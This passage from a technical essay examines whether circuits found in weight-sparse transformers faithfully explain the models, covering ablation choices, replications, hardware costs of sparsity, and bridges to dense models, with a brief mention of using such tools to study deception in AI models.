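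Sufficiency and necessity tests can each catch errors that the other misses. A circuit may be sufficient even though another pathway produces the same output, so that removing the circuit changes little. A node may also be necessary only because later layers rely on it as a constant, and in that case its necessity doesn't show how the model reached its decision.

### Zero, average or borrowed values

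The results also depend on what replaces an ablated node's activation. Suppose a neuron outputs 2 on half of all texts and 4 on the other half. Zero ablation sets it to 0 and mean ablation sets it to 3, values the neuron never produces. Resampling uses the neuron's value from another text chosen at random, so later layers still receive a 2 or a 4, but it carries no information about the current text. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Miller and colleagues that a circuit's faithfulness score can change substantially with the ablation method.

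Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* argues for resampling. When researchers call a node irrelevant, they usually mean that it carries no information the task needs. Zero and mean ablation create a slightly different model, so they come closer to testing a different claim, that the model would work equally well without the node.

Causal scrubbing extends resampling into a test of a whole explanation, including what each node is supposed to represent. It makes two kinds of replacement:

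1. If the explanation treats two activations as equivalent, swap them. In the string circuit, one channel supposedly records whether the opening quotation mark is single or double. Its value in one double-quoted text should then work in any other.
2. If the explanation treats an input to a node as irrelevant, replace it with its value from a random text.

The procedure works backward from the output to the input, making as many replacements as the explanation allows. If performance drops, the explanation is incomplete or wrong. Passing is strong evidence for the explanation, but Redwood Research acknowledges that the test can't rule out every incorrect one.

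### What the original circuits passed

Gao and colleagues' circuits passed the sufficiency and necessity tests with mean ablation, but they did not fully pass causal scrubbing, because activations that should have been interchangeable were interchangeable in only some tasks. The researchers also replaced irrelevant nodes with averages instead of values from random texts. In early experiments, they found the test much harder to pass with random values.

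Gao and colleagues defend mean ablation by arguing that unusual activations should harm performance far more often than they help. If so, mean ablation would tend to make circuits look larger than they are. The argument is reasonable for a circuit chosen in advance, but the search tries many combinations of nodes and keeps the ones that work, so it can find the rare combinations in which unusual activations help.

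They also decided against borrowing activations from the other prompt in each pair, a form of activation patching, because it can miss part of a circuit. In the task of tracking a variable's type, for example, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations between them would leave the name unchanged and wouldn't test the part of the circuit that copies it. Patching gave better scores in early experiments, but the circuits were less satisfactory.

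### A replication with simple stories

Drori carried out the replication *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* in the Anthropic Fellows Program, a research programme run by the AI company Anthropic. Drori trained two-layer models on 2 billion tokens of simple stories and tested three tasks:

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| Match a pronoun to a name | "when mia was at the park, she" |
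| Match a pronoun to the first of two names | "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her" |
| Choose a question mark or a full stop | "why do you want that key?" |

The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than the dense one, and these circuits looked interpretable. But four other results suggest that the circuits don't show what the full models do.

#### A circuit for a nonsense task

Drori changed the first task so that the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

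The nonsense circuit was three times as large, which Drori finds somewhat reassuring. But 30 nodes is still very few for a task the model had no reason to learn. The model needs to distinguish male from female names, so the search may have found the nodes that do this and a route from them to the wrong words. A small circuit that does a task well therefore doesn't show that the full model does the task that way, or at all.

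#### Missing attention

One pronoun circuit includes an attention head that, in the full model, attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit has no query or key nodes for this head, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the head's remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so the average over the whole text mostly carries information about the name.

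According to Drori, the full model couldn't have used this shortcut. Its head has other value nodes, and equal attention would presumably have mixed in information from every word. The circuit therefore leaves out the step in which the model finds the name.

#### Nodes that change meaning

Drori compared what individual nodes respond to before and after pruning:

| Node | In the pruned model | In the full model |
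|---|---|---|
| 1651, first layer | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| 244, second layer | At the last token, shows the gender of the first name | At the last token, doesn't depend on the first name |
| 1455, second layer | Separates questions from statements | Doesn't separate them |

The first change may be harmless. The node's value is higher for male names than for female ones in both models, so it could carry the same information with a constant added. The other two changes are more serious because the nodes' labels describe functions they have only after pruning. Using these labels to explain the full model's decision would therefore misdescribe both nodes.

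#### The wrong rule for choosing a pronoun

In the two-name task, every prompt used for pruning had one male and one female name. Two rules give the right pronoun on such prompts. The good rule matches the gender of the first name, and the bad rule picks the opposite of the second name's gender. For "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", both give "him". If the second name is Peter instead of Mia, the good rule still gives "him", but the bad rule gives "her".

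The full model was right 89% of the time when the names had different genders and 81% when they had the same gender, so it can't have relied mainly on the bad rule. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starting points and data orders, and 77 runs found a circuit that did the task well on the original kind of prompt. Many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero when both names had the same gender.

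Someone who found one of these circuits would have predicted that the full model fails on prompts it usually gets right. Another run of the same search could have led them to predict the opposite. Adding same-gender prompts to the search would probably prevent this error, but that fix depends on already knowing which two rules to separate, as Drori did.

### How rescaling helps a pruned model cheat

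Drori traced part of the problem to layer normalisation (LayerNorm). The final LayerNorm divides the residual stream by its overall size just before the model scores the possible next tokens. When pruning removes most of the nodes, the stream shrinks, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and enlarges what is left.

Suppose the full model's final vector has a component of 2 in the direction that favours the right answer, plus unrelated components with a combined length of 10. Its total length is √(2² + 10²) = 10.2, so dividing by that length reduces the useful component to 2 / 10.2 = 0.20. A pruned circuit might have a useful component of only 0.4, with unrelated components of length 0.3. Its total length is 0.5, so its useful component becomes 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.80. The circuit's useful component is a fifth of the full model's before division and four times as large afterwards.

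To prevent this, Drori ran the full model first, saved the numbers it divided by during normalisation, and used them in the pruned model. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. They also did better on same-gender prompts in a model with a residual stream of 3,072 entries, but worse in one with 1,024, which surprised Drori. All 100 runs on each model used the same search settings, which may have happened to suit one model better than the other. Fixing the normalisation removes one cause of unfaithful circuits, but it doesn't make the circuits faithful in general.

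Zhang found that rescaling also matters in image classifiers, even with mean ablation. Zhang's circuit search stopped normalisation from enlarging activations more than it did in the full model. Without this limit, agreement between circuits and the full dense model fell from 0.78 to 0.63, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In models with 90% of their weights pruned, it fell only from 0.74 to about 0.70. Rescaling can therefore distort comparisons between dense and sparse models, as well as individual circuits.

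Zhang also trained each circuit to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, instead of the correct labels. This objective would not have rewarded Drori's nonsense circuit, because the full model doesn't normally continue the sentences that way.

As a further check, Zhang deleted 70% of the dense model's weights without retraining it and then restored some of them. Restoring weights within the circuit for a class of pictures undid 93% of the damage to that class with one deletion method and 81% with another. Restoring the same number of weights outside the circuit undid at most 42%. So this kind of search can find parts the full model depends on, at least when it includes these safeguards.

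### How far the criticism reaches

Drori used zero ablation because it usually gave much smaller circuits than the original method's mean ablation. In hindsight, Drori thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though the one for the pronoun task would have had about 100 nodes. A commenter on Drori's post replied that zero ablation had generally produced larger circuits in their own experiments. The four results therefore show that this kind of search can go wrong, but not how often it went wrong for Gao and colleagues.

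Some of the original evidence also doesn't depend on the pruned model. Gao and colleagues used the bracket circuit to predict mistakes and found them in the full model. A circuit that described only the pruned model would be less likely to predict those mistakes. The 16-fold difference in average circuit size has no comparable support, because it depends entirely on how well the search works.

Drori blames the pruning method and says the results reveal little about whether sparse training is worthwhile. Drori proposes finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the search to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

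Finding a good measure is difficult. Drori ranked the nodes by how much removing each one hurt performance, then counted how many of the top 20 or so were in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly, but many of the missing nodes were active on most texts and had no clear meaning. Drori suspects that these nodes only keep activations in their usual range, so leaving them out may not be a serious error.

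Other tracing methods can also give unfaithful results. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a widely used tool that replaces a model's feed-forward layers with sparse features. In a toy model whose true computation was known, the tool reproduced the model's behaviour but represented a chain of several steps as a sum of separate one-step rules, which hid the intermediate steps.

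### Ablating random or adversarial subsets

A developer of a related method replied to Drori's post with a general explanation of the problem, which is that a search in a large network can remove important nodes as long as their effects cancel. Suppose node A raises the score for "he" by 5 and node B lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so the search can discard both, even though removing only one would change the score by 5.

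The proposed remedy is to stop ablating everything outside the circuit at once:

1. Choose the nodes to keep.
2. Ablate only some of the others, either at random or by using an optimiser to find the subset that does the most damage.
3. Accept the circuit only if it still works.

If each of A and B has a 50% chance of removal, the test removes exactly one of them half the time and exposes the error. The optimiser searches for such cases. According to the reply, this also makes it unnecessary to fix the normalisation. But the optimiser could break even a faithful circuit by combining small random effects, so the developers make it use the same ablations for every text in a batch.

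Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied this idea to a dense language model with 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into simple pieces that add up to the original weights, and trained a second network to estimate which pieces each token needs. The model's output should stay the same when they fully or partly remove any combination of the other pieces. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and each token needed 205 of them on average.

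The decomposition only partly passed this test. The full model's loss was 2.71. Randomly removing unneeded pieces raised it to 2.84, and removing all of them raised it to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute.

The optimiser did more damage the longer it searched. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions, and found 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. They conclude that the decomposition is somewhat robust to about 20 steps but not at all to 160, though they don't consider complete robustness desirable. The experiment shows that researchers can use this stricter test on a whole small language model, but it doesn't show whether Gao and colleagues' circuits would pass.

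### Describing single weights across all text

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid many of these problems in their study of single weights because they use neither a chosen task nor a heavily pruned model. They remove one weight at a time from an otherwise complete network, so there is little opportunity for removed parts to cancel out or for normalisation to enlarge a small remainder.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim generate the programs that describe when a weight matters by giving a language model the positions that account for 90% of its effect on predictions, with eight tokens of context on either side. They combine the two tests of each program into one score:

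score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

Recovery is the share of the damage undone by restoring the weight on the tokens where the program marks it as important, and inverse is the share undone by restoring it on all the other tokens. If recovery is 0.9 and inverse is 0.2, the score is 0.8, just above the pass mark of 0.75. A program that marked 40% of tokens at random would score about 0.4. Because a program can mark at most half the tokens, random guessing should never score much above 0.5.

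#### Testing the descriptions on new text

With up to 100 programs per weight, some will fit the original text by luck, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim divided their text into 12 parts. They used one part to write and choose the programs, one for a single check on new text, and the other ten for a stricter check. A weight passed the stricter check if its average score over the ten parts reliably cleared the pass mark. The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed.

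| Model | Original text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The sparse models lead in every column, but the size of the lead depends heavily on the test. Drori's sparse model has 1.6 times the dense model's share on the original text and more than six times its share on ten new samples. In the sparse models, 85–90% of the variation in scores between weights persisted from one sample to another, compared with 47% in Pythia-70m, which means that many of the dense models' apparent successes were due to chance.

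Published summaries of the study give different figures. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, the ICML version, reports 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. These ranges match the results of the check on a single new sample. The abstract of the longer version gives 12–31%, which doesn't match any column in the table. The strictest figures, 15.0% and 9.6%, are the safest estimate of how many weights have descriptions that hold up on new text.

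#### What the percentages leave out

The percentages depend on what the programs can check. One weight in the string circuit keeps the model from closing a quotation too early. Programs that could check only the current token scored at best −0.98, because a quotation mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. When they could also check the previous eight tokens, the score rose to 0.83.

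Very weak weights are also hard to describe. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined a neuron in Drori's sparse model that responds to verbs of speech and has 86 nonzero input weights. For 66 of them, the effect was too small to measure reliably. Of the other 20, six strengthen the neuron's response to verbs such as "said" and "whispered", three weaken its response to words such as "thought" and "believed", and seven respond to commas and full stops. Labelling the whole neuron "verbs of speech" would miss most of these roles.

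The percentages don't cover attention, which carries out much of the computation in all three circuits that Gao and colleagues explained by hand. Removing one weight at a time can also miss weights that compensate for each other, since the model may work normally until both are removed. Even with a reliable description of every weight, a researcher tracing one prediction would still have to work out which weights mattered for it and how their effects combined.

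## What weight sparsity costs, and using sparse models to explain dense ones

Even a completely faithful circuit would describe only a small, inefficient model. Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of comparable ability. They don't expect anyone to train a leading model this way.

### Why the zeros don't save time

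A weight of zero adds nothing to a sum, so a model with 1 nonzero weight in 1,000 should need only a thousandth of the multiplications. Current chips can't take advantage of this because their fastest parts, the matrix units (Tensor Cores on Nvidia chips), work on solid blocks of numbers. The chip copies a block of neighbouring weights into fast memory, multiplies the whole block, zeros included, and writes back the result.

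When the nonzero weights are scattered, the chip can skip few blocks. If 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero, a 64 × 64 block of 4,096 weights contains about four nonzero ones on average, and fewer than 2% of blocks contain only zeros. For nearly every block, the chip does 4,096 multiplications per token, only about four of which involve a nonzero weight.

The chip's general-purpose units can work on individual weights, but they are much slower. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on its matrix units and about 60 trillion on its general units. Skipping zeros on the general units is therefore faster only if it removes more than 94% of the work. Fetching scattered numbers also takes extra time, and Gao and colleagues found that the general units were more efficient only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero. Their sparsest models meet this condition, but the researchers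 didn't use software that skips zeros for training because the changes to their code would have slowed down their experiments.

### What stays dense during training

For each weight matrix, a training step involves three large multiplications. The first computes the layer's output, and the second passes the error back to the layer's input. Both involve the sparse weights, so skipping zeros could speed them up. The third multiplies two dense matrices to compute how to adjust each weight. Training needs this result even for weights that are currently zero, since any of them could become nonzero. The three take about equally long in a dense model, so even eliminating the first two would make training only about three times as fast.

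The optimiser, Adam, also keeps two running averages for every weight. A model with 1 billion weights therefore needs 2 billion averages, even if only 1 million of its weights are nonzero. When Gao and colleagues kept only the most important averages, the model trained noticeably worse.

The training method has other drawbacks. The model becomes sparse only gradually, over as much as 80% of training for the largest and sparsest models, so software designed for sparse models would help little early on. Many neurons die, meaning they stop contributing anything. Finding the largest weights and activations at every step also takes a significant share of the training time.

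### How much better engineering could recover

Gao and colleagues think researchers can solve most of these training problems. Training might estimate which zero weights are about to become important, or check only occasionally, instead of computing every adjustment at every step. In some of their experiments, making the model sparse within the first few steps led to a similar final loss. They also sped up the search for the largest values by repeatedly refining a cutoff instead of sorting the whole list. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reports that Drori's version of the training code runs about three times as fast as the original. If the original estimate reflects the slower code, sparse training would still be roughly 30 to 300 times less efficient than dense training.

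They think even a chip designed for sparse models will always do fewer multiplications per second than a dense chip of the same size. The sparse chip would need wiring that could carry any weight to any arithmetic unit, and that wiring takes up space that a dense chip can fill with more arithmetic units.

The argument is convincing about the speed of each multiplication, but the total penalty also depends on how many multiplications a model needs, and a sparse model has far fewer useful ones. Each nonzero weight may also contribute more to performance than a weight in a dense model, since widening a model without adding nonzero weights lowers its loss. In principle, these two effects could make up for some of the lost speed. Gao and colleagues still think models with scattered zeros are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones.

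### Zeros in regular patterns

Chips can skip zeros that follow a regular pattern. In 2:4 sparsity, at most two of every four neighbouring weights are nonzero. The chip stores two values with their positions, and its matrix units can run up to twice as fast. *SlideSparse* (2026) reports speeds for the weight matrices of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on Nvidia's A100 chip. Matrices with 2:4 sparsity ran 1.16 times as fast as dense ones when the chip processed 64 tokens at once, and 2.00 times as fast with 8,192 tokens. With a looser pattern that allows six nonzero weights in every eight, they ran at 0.81 and 1.40 times the dense speed, so the sparse matrices were slower at 64 tokens.

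The pattern restricts which connections a model can have, which can reduce accuracy considerably. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models with Moderately Unstructured Sparse Weight Matrices* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods of pruning a trained Llama model with 7 billion parameters. The table shows the model's perplexity.

| Weights set to zero | Wanda method | RIA method |
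|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| 50%, anywhere | 7.79 | 6.88 |
| 50%, in the 2:4 pattern | 11.6 | 11.3 |
| 70%, anywhere | 214.9 | 68.8 |

The restriction would hardly matter for a model as sparse as those of Gao and colleagues. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the positions are random, only about four groups in a billion contain more than two nonzero weights. But the gain is at most a factor of two, because the chip processes two values from every group even when both are zero. Gao and colleagues tried 2:4 sparsity and usually gained less than that, with the most benefit when between 1% and 50% of the weights were nonzero.

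Larger blocks of zeros can save more time. *Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models* (2026) tests random sparse weights in one layer of a Llama model. With custom software, the layer ran 1.49 times as fast as a dense one when the nonzero weights formed 16 × 16 blocks, and 2.33 times as fast with 64 × 64 blocks. PyTorch's standard software for such blocks was slower than dense multiplication at every block size.

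Blocks would probably make a model harder to read, though. A full 16 × 16 block connects 16 neurons to the same 16 inputs, so each neuron has at least 16 connections. In the string-closing circuit, by contrast, two neurons read from just two channels. Such circuits are easy to follow because each neuron can have its own small set of connections, but these scattered connections slow the chip down.

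Software for scattered zeros is improving too. Lu, Wang and colleagues sped up models with half their weights at zero by fitting most of the nonzero weights into the 2:4 pattern. They moved the surplus, about 18% of the nonzero weights, into empty slots elsewhere and recorded where each one belonged. Their software was the first of its kind to beat dense multiplication on modern chips with high-bandwidth memory, but only in small batches, as when a model generates text. It was slower than dense multiplication on long prompts, and an older program was faster on very sparse models.

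### Building a bridge to a dense model

OpenAI describes two ways around the inefficiency of training sparse models: finding more efficient ways to train interpretable models, and extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. For the second, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and connected the two with "bridges".

Every attention and feed-forward step has a bridge before it, so a four-layer model has eight. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which converts them back. Both multiply by a matrix, but the encoder then keeps only the largest values. A bridge is therefore much like an SAE whose features are the sparse model's residual channels. The advantage over separate SAEs is that the sparse model's own weights connect the features in one layer to those in the next.

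The sparse model still learns to predict text, but training adds three more goals:

1. **Accurate translation.** The encoder should predict the sparse model's activations from the dense model's, and the decoder should do the reverse.
2. **Switching from dense to sparse.** The dense model processes the text up to some layer, the encoder converts its activations, and the sparse model finishes. The prediction should match the dense model's.
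3. **Switching from sparse to dense.** The sparse model starts, the decoder converts its activations, and the dense model finishes. The prediction should again match the dense model's.

The second and third goals matter because a small translation error can have a large effect. A decoder could almost meet the first goal by reproducing 99% of the variation in the activations, but lose the part that records the type of quotation mark. The dense model would then close its strings incorrectly.

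#### Two steering tests

To find out whether the sparse model's channels mean anything in the dense model, Gao and colleagues changed one channel and translated the change:

1. Find a circuit for a task in the sparse model, and choose an important channel that seems to represent a concept.
2. Measure how the channel's value differs between two paired prompts, such as one with a double quotation mark and one with a single.
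3. Multiply this difference by the decoder's weights for the channel, correcting for the different scales of the two models.
4. Add the result to the dense model's activations and see how its prediction changes.

Suppose the channel is +2 for double quotation marks and −2 for single ones, and its decoder weights are (0.5, −0.1, 0). Switching from double to single changes the channel by −4, so the researchers would add −4 times the decoder weights, or (−2, 0.4, 0), to the dense model's activations. They can also add a fraction of this, such as half.

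The quotation-mark test worked well. As the researchers strengthened the change, the dense model became much more likely to use a single quotation mark to close a string that opened with a double one.

The second test concerned whether a line of code should end in a colon, as after "while True", or a new line, as after "return True". The researchers chose a channel that is strongly negative on lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except". On a prompt ending in "return True", they moved the channel towards its value for "while True", which made a colon more likely, but the probability rose less steeply than in the first test. They describe this as partly editing the dense model's representation.

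### What a sparse model would have to show

These tests show that a sparse model can identify directions that affect a dense model's output, but identifying them doesn't explain how the dense model works. A researcher could probably find a similar direction without a sparse model, by subtracting the dense model's average activations on single-quoted strings from those on double-quoted ones. Comparing the two methods would show whether the bridge adds anything.

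Because the sparse model's main advantage is its readable connections, a stronger test would check those too. Suppose the sparse weights imply that raising channel A by 1 raises channel B, one layer later, by 0.5. The researchers could translate the change to A into the dense model, run its next layer and use the encoder to see whether B rises by about 0.5. If B's equivalent rose as predicted for every connection in a circuit, that would suggest the dense model goes through the same steps. Both steering tests changed a single channel near the end of the model and looked at the final prediction, so they don't show whether the intermediate steps match.

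The bridges also have to translate nearly everything, because any part of the dense model's activations that a bridge loses is missing from the explanation, and a rare behaviour could depend on it. One could check for such losses by switching between the two models several times in a single run and seeing whether the predictions still match the dense model's, including its mistakes. With eight attention and feed-forward steps that can each come from either model, there are 256 combinations. Gao and colleagues trained only on those with a single switch.

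Even perfect translation would leave some doubt about what happens between two bridges, because two layers can turn the same input into the same output in different ways. The circuit would also have to be faithful to the sparse model, and Drori's results show that circuits can be unfaithful.

Gao and colleagues found that tokens that are hard for a sparse model to predict tend to be hard for a dense one too. The correlation was about as strong as between two dense models trained from different random starting points. This is encouraging, but the same tokens can be hard for two models that compute their predictions differently.

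*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* gives a reason for caution about using sparse models to explain dense ones. It compares circuits from a dense model and a model with 75% of its weights at zero, trained separately to predict steps in simple logical proofs. The overlap between their ten strongest groups of connections was 0.163, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.155 for random choices. Their most important attention heads seemed to overlap much more, at 0.666, but many heads had tied scores, and breaking the ties at random reduced the overlap to 0.028.

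Low overlap doesn't prove that the models work differently, because in one example both followed the same broad steps using different components. But it does mean that we can't simply treat a circuit from a separately trained sparse model as the dense model's own. Bridges are meant to solve this problem.

### Working on the dense model directly

Drori's published code can train bridges, but the post reports no results from them. Other researchers have tried to avoid using a second model. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* splits up the dense model's own weight matrices, so it doesn't have to translate activations between models. It also tests other ways of splitting the matrices as controls, to separate the effect of sparse connections from the effect of splitting alone. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses further training to concentrate the circuit behind one behaviour.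 Whenever a method changes a model to make it readable, researchers also have to show that the new circuit explains the original model.

Bridges might still be useful for studying superposition. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing linked sparse and dense models to identify interference weights, which are connections that exist only because features share space. A 2026 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes one such weight in a trained transformer. The weight connects "IN" to a token that never follows it in the training text, so its only effect is to make predictions worse. A sparse model that reproduced the useful connections but not this one would be easier to read, but it would no longer predict all of the dense model's errors.

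A more basic objection is that dense models may not need this treatment. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata attributes many of the unreadable neurons in an influential early image model to flaws in the model's design, not to superposition. With ordinary design improvements and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the model's last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, sparse training would help less with labelling neurons, but a dense model would still have far more connections to trace than a sparse one.

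### Narrow behaviours

Explaining everything a leading model does would take far too much compute, so Gao and colleagues propose training a bridged sparse model only on text related to one important behaviour, such as deception, refusal or goal-seeking. The result might support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

The difficulty is choosing the training text. A sparse model trained on known examples of deception might miss kinds the examples don't include. It could also learn a rule that matches the dense model on those examples but not elsewhere, as many of Drori's pronoun circuits did.

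The experiments with logical proofs show what researchers can learn from a narrow sparse model, though they didn't use bridges or study a safety-related behaviour. Some tasks need one rule, such as combining proofs of p and q into a proof of "p and q", and others need two. In the 75% sparse model, the researchers removed the parts of each two-rule circuit that didn't appear in the matching one-rule circuits. Accuracy on the two-rule tasks fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94.0%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the one-rule tasks stayed above 99%. The removed parts therefore seem to help the model combine rules. However, the model learned only these proofs, so the experiment doesn't show whether researchers could isolate a behaviour such as deception from everything else a general model does.

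### Sparse experts

Gao and colleagues also suggest making the experts in a mixture-of-experts model weight-sparse. A chip can efficiently skip a whole expert, but not scattered zeros inside one.

Using weight-sparse experts in a mixture of experts would reduce the compute a readable model needs, but it might not reduce that compute relative to an ordinary model's. A developer would compare the model with an ordinary mixture of experts, which skips idle experts just as efficiently. The scattered zeros inside the active experts would still slow the sparse version down. Its relative compute would fall only if weight-sparse experts needed fewer extra parameters than other weight-sparse models to reach a given accuracy.

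### A readable model at the level of GPT-3

The most ambitious proposal is to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Gao and colleagues hope that sparse and dense models of all sizes share circuit patterns. If so, researchers who fully understood a model of moderate ability would know what to look for in leading models, even without a bridge between the two.

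GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs by the formula 6 · Nₐ · D. If an equally capable sparse model needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, training it would take between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. Newer training methods can reach the same ability with less compute, which would lower these estimates. Nobody knows whether the multiplier would stay the same at that scale, and Gao and colleagues say they are unlikely to scale up drastically without further research on efficiency.

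The circuits would also be much larger. Daniel Kokotajlo, replying to Gao and colleagues' announcement, points out that the circuitry for a model's high-level goals presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect complex behaviours to produce extremely large circuits, which people might need automated tools to understand. They also accept that capable models may do some tasks in ways that have no simple description. More efficient training wouldn't make those circuits understandable.
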